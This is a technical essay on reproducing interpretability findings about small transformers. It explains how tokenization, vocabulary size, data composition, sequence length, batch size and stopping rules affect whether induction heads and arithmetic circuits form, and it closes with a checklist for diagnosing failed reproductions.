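In the subword model, an ordinary induction head can finish the name by matching "Tar" with the earlier "Tar" and attending to "kov". In the character model, the last letter read is "r", which has already occurred three times, followed by a space, a "k" and an "s". A head that matches only the current letter would split its attention among these three. To pick out the "k", it has to match "ar", so its keys need information about two earlier letters instead of one. In the word model, "Tarkov" is a single token, so there is no partial name to finish.

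A reproducer can make the attention patterns the same size by adding up the columns that belong to each word and averaging the rows, but this can make a head look more accurate than it is. In the character model, the head that splits its attention puts a third of it on the "k" and another third on the space before the first "Tarkov". Once the columns are added up, the row for "r" shows two-thirds on the right word, although only one-third is on the right letter. It is safer to test both models for the same behaviour, each on random sequences of its own tokens.

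### A staircase that needs one token per digit

Some published patterns exist only because of the tokenizer. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer model to add five-digit numbers, with one token for each digit and symbol. The question and answer "54321+77779=132100" take up 18 tokens, so the attention pattern has 18 rows. From the equals sign onwards, the heads attend to pairs of digits from left to right, starting with the 5 and the first 7. In each new row, attention moves one digit to the right in both numbers, forming two parallel staircases.

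The model has three heads, and each attends to a given pair of digits in a different row. Together they provide the information needed to compute one digit of the answer. For the thousands digit, their roles are as follows.

1. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
2. Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to ten or more, or to exactly nine.
3. The last checks whether the tens digits produce a carry, which matters if the hundreds add up to nine.

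The feed-forward layer then combines the three results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorised all 60 combinations, but they didn't test this. They tested the heads on questions that involve no carrying. Removing the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

With a different tokenizer, the staircase would disappear. According to *IGC* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so it would read the same sum as eight tokens: "543", "21", "+", "777", "79", "=", "132" and "100". Only two rows would predict parts of the answer, so a staircase could have at most two steps. The groups in the question and the answer also cover different digit places. The answer token "100" contains the hundreds digit, but the hundreds digits of the question are in "543" and "777". Both answer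 tokens depend on all four number tokens, so both rows might attend to the same places.

The number of heads also affects the attention pattern. The model learned addition with two, three or four heads, and Quirke and Barez chose three because that gave the clearest pattern. With two heads, one head attended to several pairs at once, and with four, two of the staircases coincided. Someone who guessed four when reproducing the work might therefore see a different pattern in a model that adds equally well.

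Quirke and Barez also trained a second model with a new seed, a different optimiser and a plus sign in front of the answer. It used the same steps and had the same weakness, as it failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555. One extra model is a small sample, but the three changes together did not alter the method the model learned.

### Predicting a digit or a whole number

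A tokenizer determines both what a model reads and how much it must predict in each step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* separates these two effects. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers with an embedding size of 256 on three-digit addition, independently splitting the question and the answer into either digits or whole numbers. All the models shared one vocabulary, so the architecture stayed the same. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints of each type.

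| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% |

A model that answers in digits chooses among ten options at each step and gets a separate training signal for each digit. A model that answers in whole numbers chooses among a thousand options and gets no credit for an answer with only two correct digits. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer tokens drive the difference in performance. Their training curves support this, since models that answered in digits learned in similar ways however the question was tokenized. The table supports it less well, because changing only the question tokens raised accuracy from 85.3 to 98.9 per cent among models that answered in whole numbers.

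The team then trained simple classifiers to read each answer digit from the residual stream at the equals sign. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, the classifiers could read only the first digit written and stayed near chance on the others. These models wrote the units digit first, so they could work out each digit without knowing any later one. In models that wrote the answer as a single token, the classifiers could read all three digits by the last layer.

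Writing the hundreds first changes the task, because the first digit may depend on a carry from digits the model hasn't written yet. When Baeumel and colleagues switched to this order, classifier accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read numbers digit by digit and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read each number as one token. Both types wrote their answers one digit at a time, so the tokenization of the question mattered too. Digit order is therefore another setting to look for. Reproducing Quirke and Barez's model with the units first would remove the carrying problem that its three heads handle.

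Large language models show a similar difference. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports reading all the digits of a result from Llama 3, which uses three-digit tokens, but mainly the first digit from Gemma and Mistral, which use single-digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) predicts that models with these two kinds of tokenizer process sums differently, because they learn different tasks in training. Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral also differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing the small models.

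Naming the model family may not be enough to identify the tokenizer. As *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes, early Llama versions split numbers into single digits, while newer ones have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models tokenized numbers. Another 83 compared models that tokenized numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

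### Vocabulary size

Researchers who train small language models often shrink an existing vocabulary, because the full one would account for most of the parameters. *Structural Inference* (2025) studied a two-layer attention-only model with a GPT-2 vocabulary cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained more models with the same architecture and vocabulary, and reported their size as 3 million parameters. The earlier formula gives 3.08 million for an embedding size of 256. With the full vocabulary, the same model would have 26.3 million parameters, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding tables.

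"Reduced to 5,000 tokens" can mean at least two things. The tokenizer may split rare words into smaller pieces that are still in the vocabulary, or it may replace every missing token with one "unknown" token. In the second case, two different rare words can become the same token, and an induction head could respond to a repeat that isn't in the text. Wang and Murfet say that they used the first 5,000 tokens, but this doesn't specify how the tokenizer handles the rest.

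A smaller vocabulary probably gives a model more practice at induction if the tokenizer splits rare words. In a text sample that Wang and Murfet highlight, the tokens most strongly linked to the induction circuit are in repeats of rare biological terms. The more pieces a term is split into, the more of them the model can predict by copying.

A very small vocabulary can also distort the test for induction heads. Suppose the test shows a random block of n tokens twice, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens. If a head divides its attention evenly among the tokens that followed each earlier copy of the current one, its average prefix-matching score is at most

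(V/n) × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ⁿ)

For 26 letters and blocks of 50, this value is 0.45, so a head that finds every match would fail the 0.5 threshold in the earlier example of a written standard. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the same head would score above 0.99. A threshold from a paper with a large vocabulary therefore can't be applied unchanged to a model with a 26-letter vocabulary.

Direct comparisons of tokenizers have mostly measured performance. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizer and found that the choice mattered more for multilingual tasks than for English ones. This result is mildly reassuring for someone who has to guess an English model's tokenizer and only wants to match its accuracy, but it doesn't apply to attention patterns.

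### The start token

Attention heads often put unused attention on the start token, so leaving that token out can change how an attention pattern looks. Suppose the start token has a score of 3 and nine other tokens each have a score of 0. Softmax gives the start token 0.69 of the attention and each of the others 0.03. Without the start token, each of the nine gets 0.11. The head's attention now looks uniform instead of concentrated, even though its parameters are the same.

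*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the best available lead on trained models, classified 30 heads in each of three language models. Six heads attended mainly to the first token in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, three in the 410-million-parameter one, and none in a 124-million-parameter model trained on other web text. The paper suggests that start tokens in Pythia's training data may be the reason. But the models also differ in their training text, and the count depends on how many heads are examined. In the larger Pythia model, examining 80 heads instead of 30 raised the count from 3 to 20. Training one small model with and without a start token, at ten seeds each, would be a much better test and take only 20 runs.

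The analysis should handle the start token the same way training did. If a library adds a start token to the input of a model trained without one, the first column of every attention pattern corresponds to a token whose embedding the model never learned to use.

### Examples seen once or many times

"We trained on 100,000 examples" could mean a fixed set that the model saw repeatedly or a stream of new ones. With a fixed set, a model can memorise the answers. Quirke and Barez avoided this by drawing new questions for every batch. Their model saw far less than 1 per cent of the 10 billion possible questions, so it had to learn a general method.

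New samples don't have this effect when there are few possible questions. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769, and 100 training steps with 512 random questions each will cover about 98 per cent of them. To test whether the model can answer questions it wasn't trained on, the reproducer has to hold some back from the start.

Training on a fixed share of the questions can also lead to grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising. Someone who inspects the model during the delay will find perfect training accuracy but probably not the circuit that the paper describes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measure the delay from the step at which accuracy on training questions reaches 99 per cent to the step at which accuracy on unseen questions does. For networks trained with AdamW, they propose

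delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. V_mem is the sum of the squared weights when the model has memorised its examples, and V* is the lower value at which it begins to answer unseen ones. κ is a measured constant, about 0.24 for their one-layer transformers. If the learning rate is 0.001, the weight decay is 1 and the sum has to fall to a tenth, the delay is about 4,800 steps. With PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01, it is about 480,000. A reproducer who left the default in place might stop long before the circuit formed.

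The formula's average error was 17.7 per cent on 26 runs that the team hadn't used to fit it. In six other runs, the team either removed weight decay or froze the overall size of the weights as soon as the model had memorised its examples. None of these six models learned to answer unseen questions, while the models in all three unaltered runs did. The work is a preprint, mostly by researchers at a company. It covers only small algorithmic tasks, so the formula's constants may not carry over to other models.

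The share of questions used for training affects whether the general circuit forms. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* argues that memorising each additional example requires larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. Weight decay therefore favours memorising when there are few examples and the general rule when there are enough. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the pairs for modulus 113, or about 3,800. Someone reproducing their work who guessed a much smaller share could get a model that answers every training question correctly but contains no general circuit, however long it trains.

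Even with the right data, the outcome can depend on the seed. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million parameters on about 500,000 sums in which every number was short enough to be one token. The models saw each sum about 1,000 times. Of two AdamW runs with different seeds, one eventually learned to answer unseen sums and the other never did. How the models represented numbers also varied with the seed and the optimiser. The representations were consistent on sums of up to nine digits, where long numbers take several tokens.

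Fu and colleagues attribute the consistency to the tokenizer. When it splits numbers into three-digit groups, each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, which encourages periodic representations. But there are far more nine-digit sums than three-digit ones, so the two experiments also differed in how often the models saw the same example. To separate the explanations, one could train a model on a fixed set of 500,000 nine-digit sums, repeated as often as the three-digit sums were.

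### Two student reproductions

Two groups of students at Delft University of Technology varied the vocabulary, length and amount of data while reproducing *Learning Transformer Programs*, a 2023 paper by Friedman, Wettig and Chen. The paper describes how to train modified transformers that software can convert into readable code. In the main type of attention head, each position attends to exactly one token, or to the start token if nothing matches. The reproductions are student projects published as blog posts, so they deserve less weight than peer-reviewed work, but the students describe their failures in useful detail.

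Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues reran five tasks in *Reproduction Blog*, using the numbers of layers and heads that the paper reported. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Vocabulary | Maximum length | Reverse | Histogram | Double histogram | Sort | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 64.1 | 100.0 | 82.1 |
| 8 | 16 | 62.8 | 99.9 | 81.7 | 99.1 | 74.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 42.1 | 99.9 | 71.3 | 88.1 | 53.8 |

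Larger vocabularies and longer strings made some tasks, such as reversing a string, much harder, while others, such as counting how often each symbol occurs (the histogram task), stayed easy. Part of the reason may be that the same number of examples then covers a much smaller share of the possible strings. A vocabulary of eight symbols gives about 17 million strings of length eight, and a vocabulary of sixteen gives about 18 billion billion strings of length sixteen.

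More data helped where this explanation predicts it should. With a vocabulary of 8 and a maximum length of 16, accuracy on reversal rose from 41 per cent with 5,000 examples to 78 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 16, accuracy peaked at 55 per cent with 50,000 examples, then fell to 51 per cent.

The double-histogram result in the first row is a failed reproduction, because the original paper reported 98.4 per cent for the same settings. Sochirca and colleagues suspect that the original authors changed some settings without reporting it. The amount of data probably isn't the cause, because accuracy stayed between 63 and 68 per cent at all five dataset sizes. The seed might explain part of the gap, because the original paper reports the best of five models, chosen on validation data. Two of the students' results for this task, apparently with the same settings, were 82 and 71 per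 cent, so single runs are a poor guide to accuracy on this task.

In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, the second group, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, trained five models for each combination of layers, heads and feed-forward units. With the settings the original paper lists as best, they matched or beat its accuracy on most tasks, which suggests those settings are usually sufficient. They also found that the original paper gives one layer as the best choice for the histogram task, although its appendix says the search covered only two and three.

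Oosterlaar and colleagues also trained models on strings of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 symbols, then tested most of them on strings up to ten symbols longer. Models trained on a wider range of lengths usually did better, which the researchers attribute to the variety. But the tests also became easier in relative terms, because ten extra symbols double the length of a 10-symbol string and add only a quarter to a 40-symbol one.

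### The number of tasks in the data

A dataset can contain millions of examples and still teach a model very few tasks. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, varied the two separately. Each of their tasks has the form

z = ax + by (modulo 29)

where a and b define the task. The model never sees a and b. It gets a series of worked examples and has to infer the rule from them. For a = 2 and b = 3, a sequence might begin "4 5 23, 10 6 9", because 8 + 15 = 23, and 20 + 18 = 38, which leaves 9.

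He et al. trained transformers on between 8 and 512 of the 841 possible tasks, and also varied the share of number pairs (x, y) that appeared in training. A larger share of pairs helped models answer unseen pairs, as in ordinary grokking. But six-layer models could solve unseen tasks only when training included at least 256 tasks. These models worked out the rule from the examples, and did somewhat worse on the training tasks as a result. Models trained on fewer tasks seemed to recognise which training task a sequence came from and apply a memorised rule.

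With exactly 256 tasks, six-layer models learned to solve new tasks but lost the ability as training continued. Four-layer models kept it, and two-layer models never gained it. Someone reproducing the work who guessed the wrong number of tasks, or trained a six-layer model for too long, could therefore get a memorising model and wrongly conclude that the original result was a fluke.

The makeup of each batch also matters. He and colleagues gave every task equal space in each batch, used the same number pairs for all the tasks, and chose the training tasks in related groups of four. When they filled batches at random instead, the models learned none of the tasks, so someone reproducing the work could use the correct examples and still fail because of how they were batched.

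### Which examples and which tokens count

Chan, Santoro and colleagues reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) that the mix of training examples can determine whether a model learns from its context. Their transformers learned from context when items appeared in clusters and many classes were rare. When a few classes were very common and most were rare, a model could both learn from context and memorise.

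Fu and colleagues altered the numbers in 10 billion tokens of web text, then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On the original text, agreement beyond chance was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.29 when they swapped the numbers in each passage for those from another, and to chance when they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency. Yet the embeddings showed almost the same periodic peaks in all three cases, so a replication that checked only for the peaks would succeed even on text with random numbers.

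Rare examples can matter out of proportion to their number. In five-digit addition, a carry from the units passes through all the other columns only if the units add up to at least ten and each of the other four pairs adds up to nine. The probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000, so 1.5 million random questions would contain about 68 such cases. Quirke and Barez made long carries more frequent to speed up training, and mention this only in an appendix. Their paper is also unclear about the amount of data. The main text gives 1.8 million training questions and the appendix about 1.5 million, while the caption to a list of losses describes 5,000 batches of 64, which is 320,000 questions.

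Wang and Murfet showed that a few extra examples can even change which algorithm a model learns. Their transformers had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. They tested each model on the omitted sequences to see which rule it had learned, since only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

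| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| original | 0.310 |
| with extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| with extra "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Each row covers 100 models, from ten seeds and ten orders of the data. An "almost nested" sequence is correct except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, as in "(()())))". Both rules reject it, so the extra examples didn't show which rule to follow, but all 100 models trained with them learned to count. Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of both changes from measurements of how much freedom each solution leaves the weights. For the "almost equal" sequences, those measurements didn't change as they had expected, so their explanation is less certain than the result. A paper that reported only that "half of the sequences were correctly nested" would omit the detail that decided which rule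 the models learned.

Wang and Murfet also changed how an induction circuit formed without changing the training text. In the two-layer models with 5,000 tokens, they identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, such as the later parts of repeated phrases. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weight. Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0, while with weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores than with a weight of 1. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, and those with a weight of 4 often had three.

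Unsurprisingly, a model fails to learn induction when training never rewards it. The experiment shows that the weight given to each token in the loss is a separate training setting, which authors can easily forget to report. The loss used by He and colleagues counted only every third token, the answer to each worked example. In their addition experiments, Baeumel and colleagues and Fu and colleagues counted only the tokens after the equals sign. Anyone who reproduces these experiments with a loss on every token also trains the model to predict the random numbers in the question, which it cannot do. In PyTorch code, the data-loading script is a good place to start looking for this setting, because the standard loss function by default ignores any target with the value −100.

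## Setting sequence length, batch size and number of training steps

A retrained model with the right architecture and data may still lack an induction head because training stopped before one formed. How long a head takes to form depends on the sequence length and the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update). A paper may report the length of training in updates, also called steps, or in tokens, and converting between them requires both the batch size and the sequence length.

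### Changing one setting at a time

Aoyama and colleagues measured both effects in two-layer models with eight heads per layer, an embedding size of 768 and about 50 million parameters. Each model was trained for one pass over 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the sequence length from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16, and the batch size from 4 to 512 at a sequence length of 1,024 tokens. They saved 30 checkpoints per model, most of them early in training, and tracked the prefix-matching score of the best head.

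No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, and any that formed at 32 tokens were very weak. Above 32 tokens, the heads formed later with shorter sequences, and their scores rose more slowly once they started to form. With larger batches, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the best head had a lower score at the end of training.

The lower final scores may come from the fixed number of tokens, which gave heads in the large-batch model far fewer updates in which to improve. At a sequence length of 1,024, a billion tokens allow about 244,000 updates with a batch size of 4, but only about 1,900 with a batch size of 512. The experiment doesn't show whether those heads would still be weaker if both models had the same number of updates. The large-batch model also seemed to fail at completing repeated sequences when the team counted only correct top predictions, although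 the average rank of the correct token had improved abruptly.

### A formula for when the heads form

To date the formation of a head, the team fitted three connected straight lines to the curve of scores: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They took the point where the rise begins as the emergence point, and found that

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before that point, B the batch size and C the sequence length. The numerator is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16, the formula gives

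C = 128: U = 574,000 / (2.79 × 20.3) ≈ 10,200

C = 1,024: U = 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800

After 5,000 updates, a head should therefore be forming in the model trained on long sequences but not in the other.

The order reverses when training is measured in tokens instead of steps. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the short-sequence model reaches its emergence point after about 21 million tokens and the long-sequence model after about 46 million. If both runs stop at 30 million tokens, only the short-sequence model should have started to form a head. Training both models "for equally long" could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether length is measured in steps or tokens.

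The table compares the formula with measurements from six combinations that the team trained with three seeds each. The paper appears to list these measurements as base-10 logarithms, so the last column converts them to updates.

| Batch size | Sequence length | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Measured updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million | 6,700 |
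| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million | 810 |

The standard deviation across seeds was between 2 and 16 per cent, so the seed changes the timing much less than the settings do. The formula's error can be larger than the variation across seeds. At a length of 2,048, the heads took 58 per cent more updates than the formula predicts.

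### How far the formula can be trusted

Across 35 models, predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the factor B × C, which ranges from 512 to about 2 million in these models. A harder test was to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance, which is still good for a formula with only two inputs.

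Model size had no detectable effect. The 35 models include larger ones that the team trained, with up to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. But all six Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a length of 2,048, so they provide little evidence about how those two settings work in large models. For the Pythia settings, the formula gives about 390 updates, whereas Trott saw the previous-token heads appear at around step 1,000. The formula estimates when a rise starts, while Trott's figure marks a more visible stage, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a reproducer shouldn't expect a fully formed head at the predicted update.

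The choice of measure has a large effect too. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to top-prediction accuracy on repeated sequences, all three constants changed. At a batch size of 16, the refitted formula gives about 48,000 updates before accuracy improves for a sequence length of 128, and about 9,200 for a length of 1,024. After 5,000 updates, a model trained on the longer sequences could therefore have an induction head forming but show no improvement in accuracy.

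The learning-rate schedule may account for some of the effect of length. In the team's own runs, the learning rate rose from a low value over the first 1 per cent of training. With a fixed number of tokens, shorter sequences mean more updates, so this warm-up lasted about 4,900 updates at a length of 128 and 610 at a length of 1,024. If the rate rose linearly, an average warm-up update counted for about half a normal one. Allowing for this reduces the ratio between the two emergence points from 3.6 to about 3.1. The effect of length remains after this rough correction, but someone who copies the batch size and length but not the warm-up may get different timing.

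The constant of 574,000 is also specific to the team's training setup. The team's own models all used the same peak learning rate and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the team expects a different vocabulary to change the timing. For a small model with a vocabulary of 26 letters, the formula shows at best the direction of each effect.

### Why longer sequences help

Increasing either the sequence length or the batch size eightfold gives the model eight times as many tokens per update. According to the formula, the longer sequences reduce the number of updates by a factor of 3.6, and the larger batch reduces it by a factor of 2.2. A likely reason is that longer passages contain more repeated pairs of words, which make induction useful. Over 95 per cent of the passages of 16 tokens or fewer had no repeated pair.

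Aoyama and colleagues kept the length and batch size fixed and varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair from 30 to 100 per cent. No induction heads formed at 30 per cent. From 40 per cent upwards, more repeats made the score rise faster and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the score starts to rise, and the share of passages with repeats determines how steeply it rises.

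The evidence for that division is weaker than the evidence for either effect. On the team's web text, an update with 16 sequences contains about 40 repeated pairs at a length of 128 and about 1,000, or 25 times as many, at a length of 1,024. If extra repeats helped as much as extra sequences do, the number of updates would fall by a factor of 25^0.37 ≈ 3.3, close to the observed 3.6. The experiment with selected passages varied repeats by a factor of only about 2.5, which would shift the timing by a factor of 1.4. A shift of that size could easily go undetected with seven models and one seed each, so repeats may affect the timing as well.

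To study repeats, the team separated two properties of a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "red fox saw red fox eat red hen", three of the eight tokens are repeats (two of "red" and one of "fox"), so the frequency is 0.375. Only the second "red" is followed by the same token as before ("fox"), so the reliability is one third.

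The team then trained 60 models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens, which a program generated from the word-pair statistics of real text. In the second half of each sequence, the program controlled frequency, which took ten values from 0.01 to 0.9, and reliability, which took six values from 0.1 to 0.9. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contain equally many repeated pairs. When reliability is 0.1, a head that copies the token that followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

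A fitted curve separates the models with strong heads from those without:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

To be on the side with strong heads, the reliability has to be at least 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, but only 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9.

This boundary doesn't hold for natural text. The team's web text at a length of 1,024 has a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14, below the curve's threshold of 0.21, yet models trained on it form induction heads. An important difference is probably that the program applied the same repetition rates to every word in the generated text. In real text, a surname is often followed by the same token each time and "the" usually isn't, so copying can help a model in some places even when the average reliability is low. The team leaves open whether a uniform rate is a sensible way to imitate language.

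A further experiment replaced the real word-pair statistics with nine artificial sets. These differed in how common different tokens were, whether each token affected the next, and whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no set produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, the prefix-matching score showed induction heads for every set in which each token affected the next. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed for only one set, which had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural language does, along with categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens. Replacing real text with a simpler artificial source could therefore prevent induction heads from forming, even if the rate of repetition stays the same.

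In the sets where tokens didn't affect their successors, other measures were inconsistent with the prefix-matching score when repetition was high. Some heads raised the correct token's logit without attending strongly to the expected position. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest these heads may use a different mechanism.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences of only five items, and it formed several induction heads because finding the earlier match lowered the loss on every sequence. The failure at 16 tokens is therefore a result about ordinary text and doesn't show that short sequences rule out induction in general.

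### When longer sequences delay the head

In another setting, longer sequences had the opposite effect. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained four-layer transformers on a recall task. The model reads a list of key-value pairs, such as "Y I, A X, Z Y", then one of the keys, and has to give its value. After "Z", the answer is "Y". They counted the steps before accuracy reached 5 per cent and found

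steps = 0.55 × V^0.79 × P^2.25

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and P the number of pairs. With 256 tokens, the formula gives about 22,500 steps for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32. Doubling the length of the list makes learning take almost five times as long.

The team explains the delay with a simpler task, in which one layer has to attend to a single relevant token.

1. At the start of training, attention is nearly even, so in a sequence of T tokens the relevant one gets about 1/T of the weight and has little influence on the output.
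2. The layer slowly learns what to do with that token, while its attention hardly changes.
3. Once it has learned a little, attending to the token reduces the loss, so attention to it grows.
4. More attention strengthens the training signal for the rest of the layer, which in turn makes attention more useful, and performance improves suddenly.

In this simplified layer, doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the delay. An induction head needs two such attention patterns, one in each of two layers, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this is why the delay grows so steeply in the recall task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also found that longer sequences increase the delay, with the time to form an induction head growing with the square of the sequence length in a minimal version of the task.

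The two sets of results are compatible because sequence length affects the two kinds of training differently. In the recall task, each sequence has one answer, so a batch of 32 sequences provides 32 training signals regardless of list length. A longer list only adds wrong positions to choose from. A language model predicts every token, so longer sequences give it more predictions per update and more repeats to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweighed the difficulty of finding the right position among more tokens in most of their runs.

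Larger versions of the recall task take more steps to learn, but how many more is less certain. Zucchet and colleagues chose among three learning rates for each version, and larger versions needed lower rates, so some of the extra steps may come from smaller updates.

In language models, longer sequences may also eventually stop helping. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the measured number of updates by only 11 per cent, whereas the formula predicts 35 per cent. In runs with a batch size of 128 and lengths up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the longest sequences made the heads form later, but they don't know whether this holds generally or whether the harder search is the cause.

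If the sequence length is unreported, the riskier guess depends on the task. A length that is too short can delay or prevent the induction head when the model predicts every token of natural text, while a length that is too long can keep the head from forming before training ends when each sequence has a single answer. Very short sequences may still be a problem in artificial tasks. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) suggests that a model may need longer training sequences, which take more compute, to learn induction reliably instead of a shortcut based on position.

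The model also learned up to four times faster when Zucchet and colleagues let the queried key occur several times in a list. But with too much repetition, it learned shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent value, that fail on lists without repeats.

### Deciding when to stop

A flat loss curve is a poor reason to end training. Before an induction head formed in Singh and colleagues' model, the loss settled at log 2, or about 0.69, because the model was choosing at random between the two labels in its context. Early stopping could have ended the run there.

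A fixed limit on training steps can also be too low. In the hardest versions of the single-token task, some of the transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained had not yet improved by the 50,000-step limit. If a reproduction ends this way, it shows only that no head formed within 50,000 steps, since one might have formed later. Training for much longer than the original can also be risky, because the six-layer models that He and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic learned to solve new tasks and then lost the ability.

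*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives a complete stopping rule for a small attention-only model. Training ends after 12,000 updates, or earlier if the training loss falls below 0.5. The paper also avoids a common ambiguity about batch size by explaining that the program processes 64 sequences at a time but combines the results of two such groups before each weight update, for an effective batch size of 128. Someone who found only the 64 in the code would train with half the original batch size.

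The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can tell when an induction head formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that each public Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, starting from the untrained model. OLMo, another open family of language models, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first comes after 4 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues excluded OLMo because its induction heads had probably formed by then.

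For a small model, it makes sense to space checkpoints by a constant ratio. If each comes 20 per cent later than the last, 35 checkpoints cover updates 100 to 50,000. Saving them more often would add little, because changing the seed alone can move the emergence point by about 15 per cent.

A record of the run could then read, "Sequence length 128, effective batch size 16, 50,000 updates (102 million tokens), warm-up over the first 500 updates, first checkpoint at update 100 and each later one at an update number 20 per cent higher, stopped at the planned limit." The planned limit affects training even if the run ends early, because many schedules lower the learning rate according to how much of the planned training remains.

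A token count without these details is hard to reuse. In the table above, the predicted amount ranges from 16 million to 407 million tokens, so any token threshold for forming induction heads applies only to one combination of batch size and sequence length. This limits the proposal in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) that heads form once the model has been trained on enough tokens. The paper reports a sudden rise in induction scores between steps 1,400 and 1,500, which continued even when the team masked 95 per cent of the training samples in that window. This makes it unlikely that a few special examples trigger the head. Later accounts also give different token counts for the same study. For the models of Olsson and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues give 1 to 3 billion.

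Sometimes a reproducer knows the original batch size but lacks the compute to use it. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes a sensible check for this case, in which the team ran most of its experiments on language models with 32 sequences per batch, then repeated one with the original 1,024. The three effects it compared stayed in the same order, but their sizes were less stable, so the team compared sizes only between runs with the same batch size. A similar check for an induction head would be to train one model at the full batch size and see whether the head still forms, without expecting it to form at the same update or reach the same score.

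## Finding the cause when a reproduction fails, and reporting the result

If the best head in a retrained model scores close to chance on the induction test, there are several possible causes. It makes sense to check the analysis first, because that takes minutes and retraining can take days. Later checks also depend on earlier ones. If the measuring code is faulty, the scores from any additional seeds will be faulty too.

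| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the analysis give the published result on the original weights, if the authors released them? | The two analyses agree, so the difference arose in training. | The training settings aren't to blame. Look for a bug, a different analysis setting or an error in the paper. |
| 2. Does the retrained model's loss match the reported one? | A gross failure of training is unlikely. | The models aren't comparable yet, so a missing head is no evidence against the claim. |
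| 3. Does the measuring code find the pattern in a model known to have it? | The code can detect the pattern. | Fix the code before training anything else. |
| 4. Does the pattern appear with other seeds? | The settings allow it, and what remains is how often it forms. | One unlucky seed isn't the cause. |
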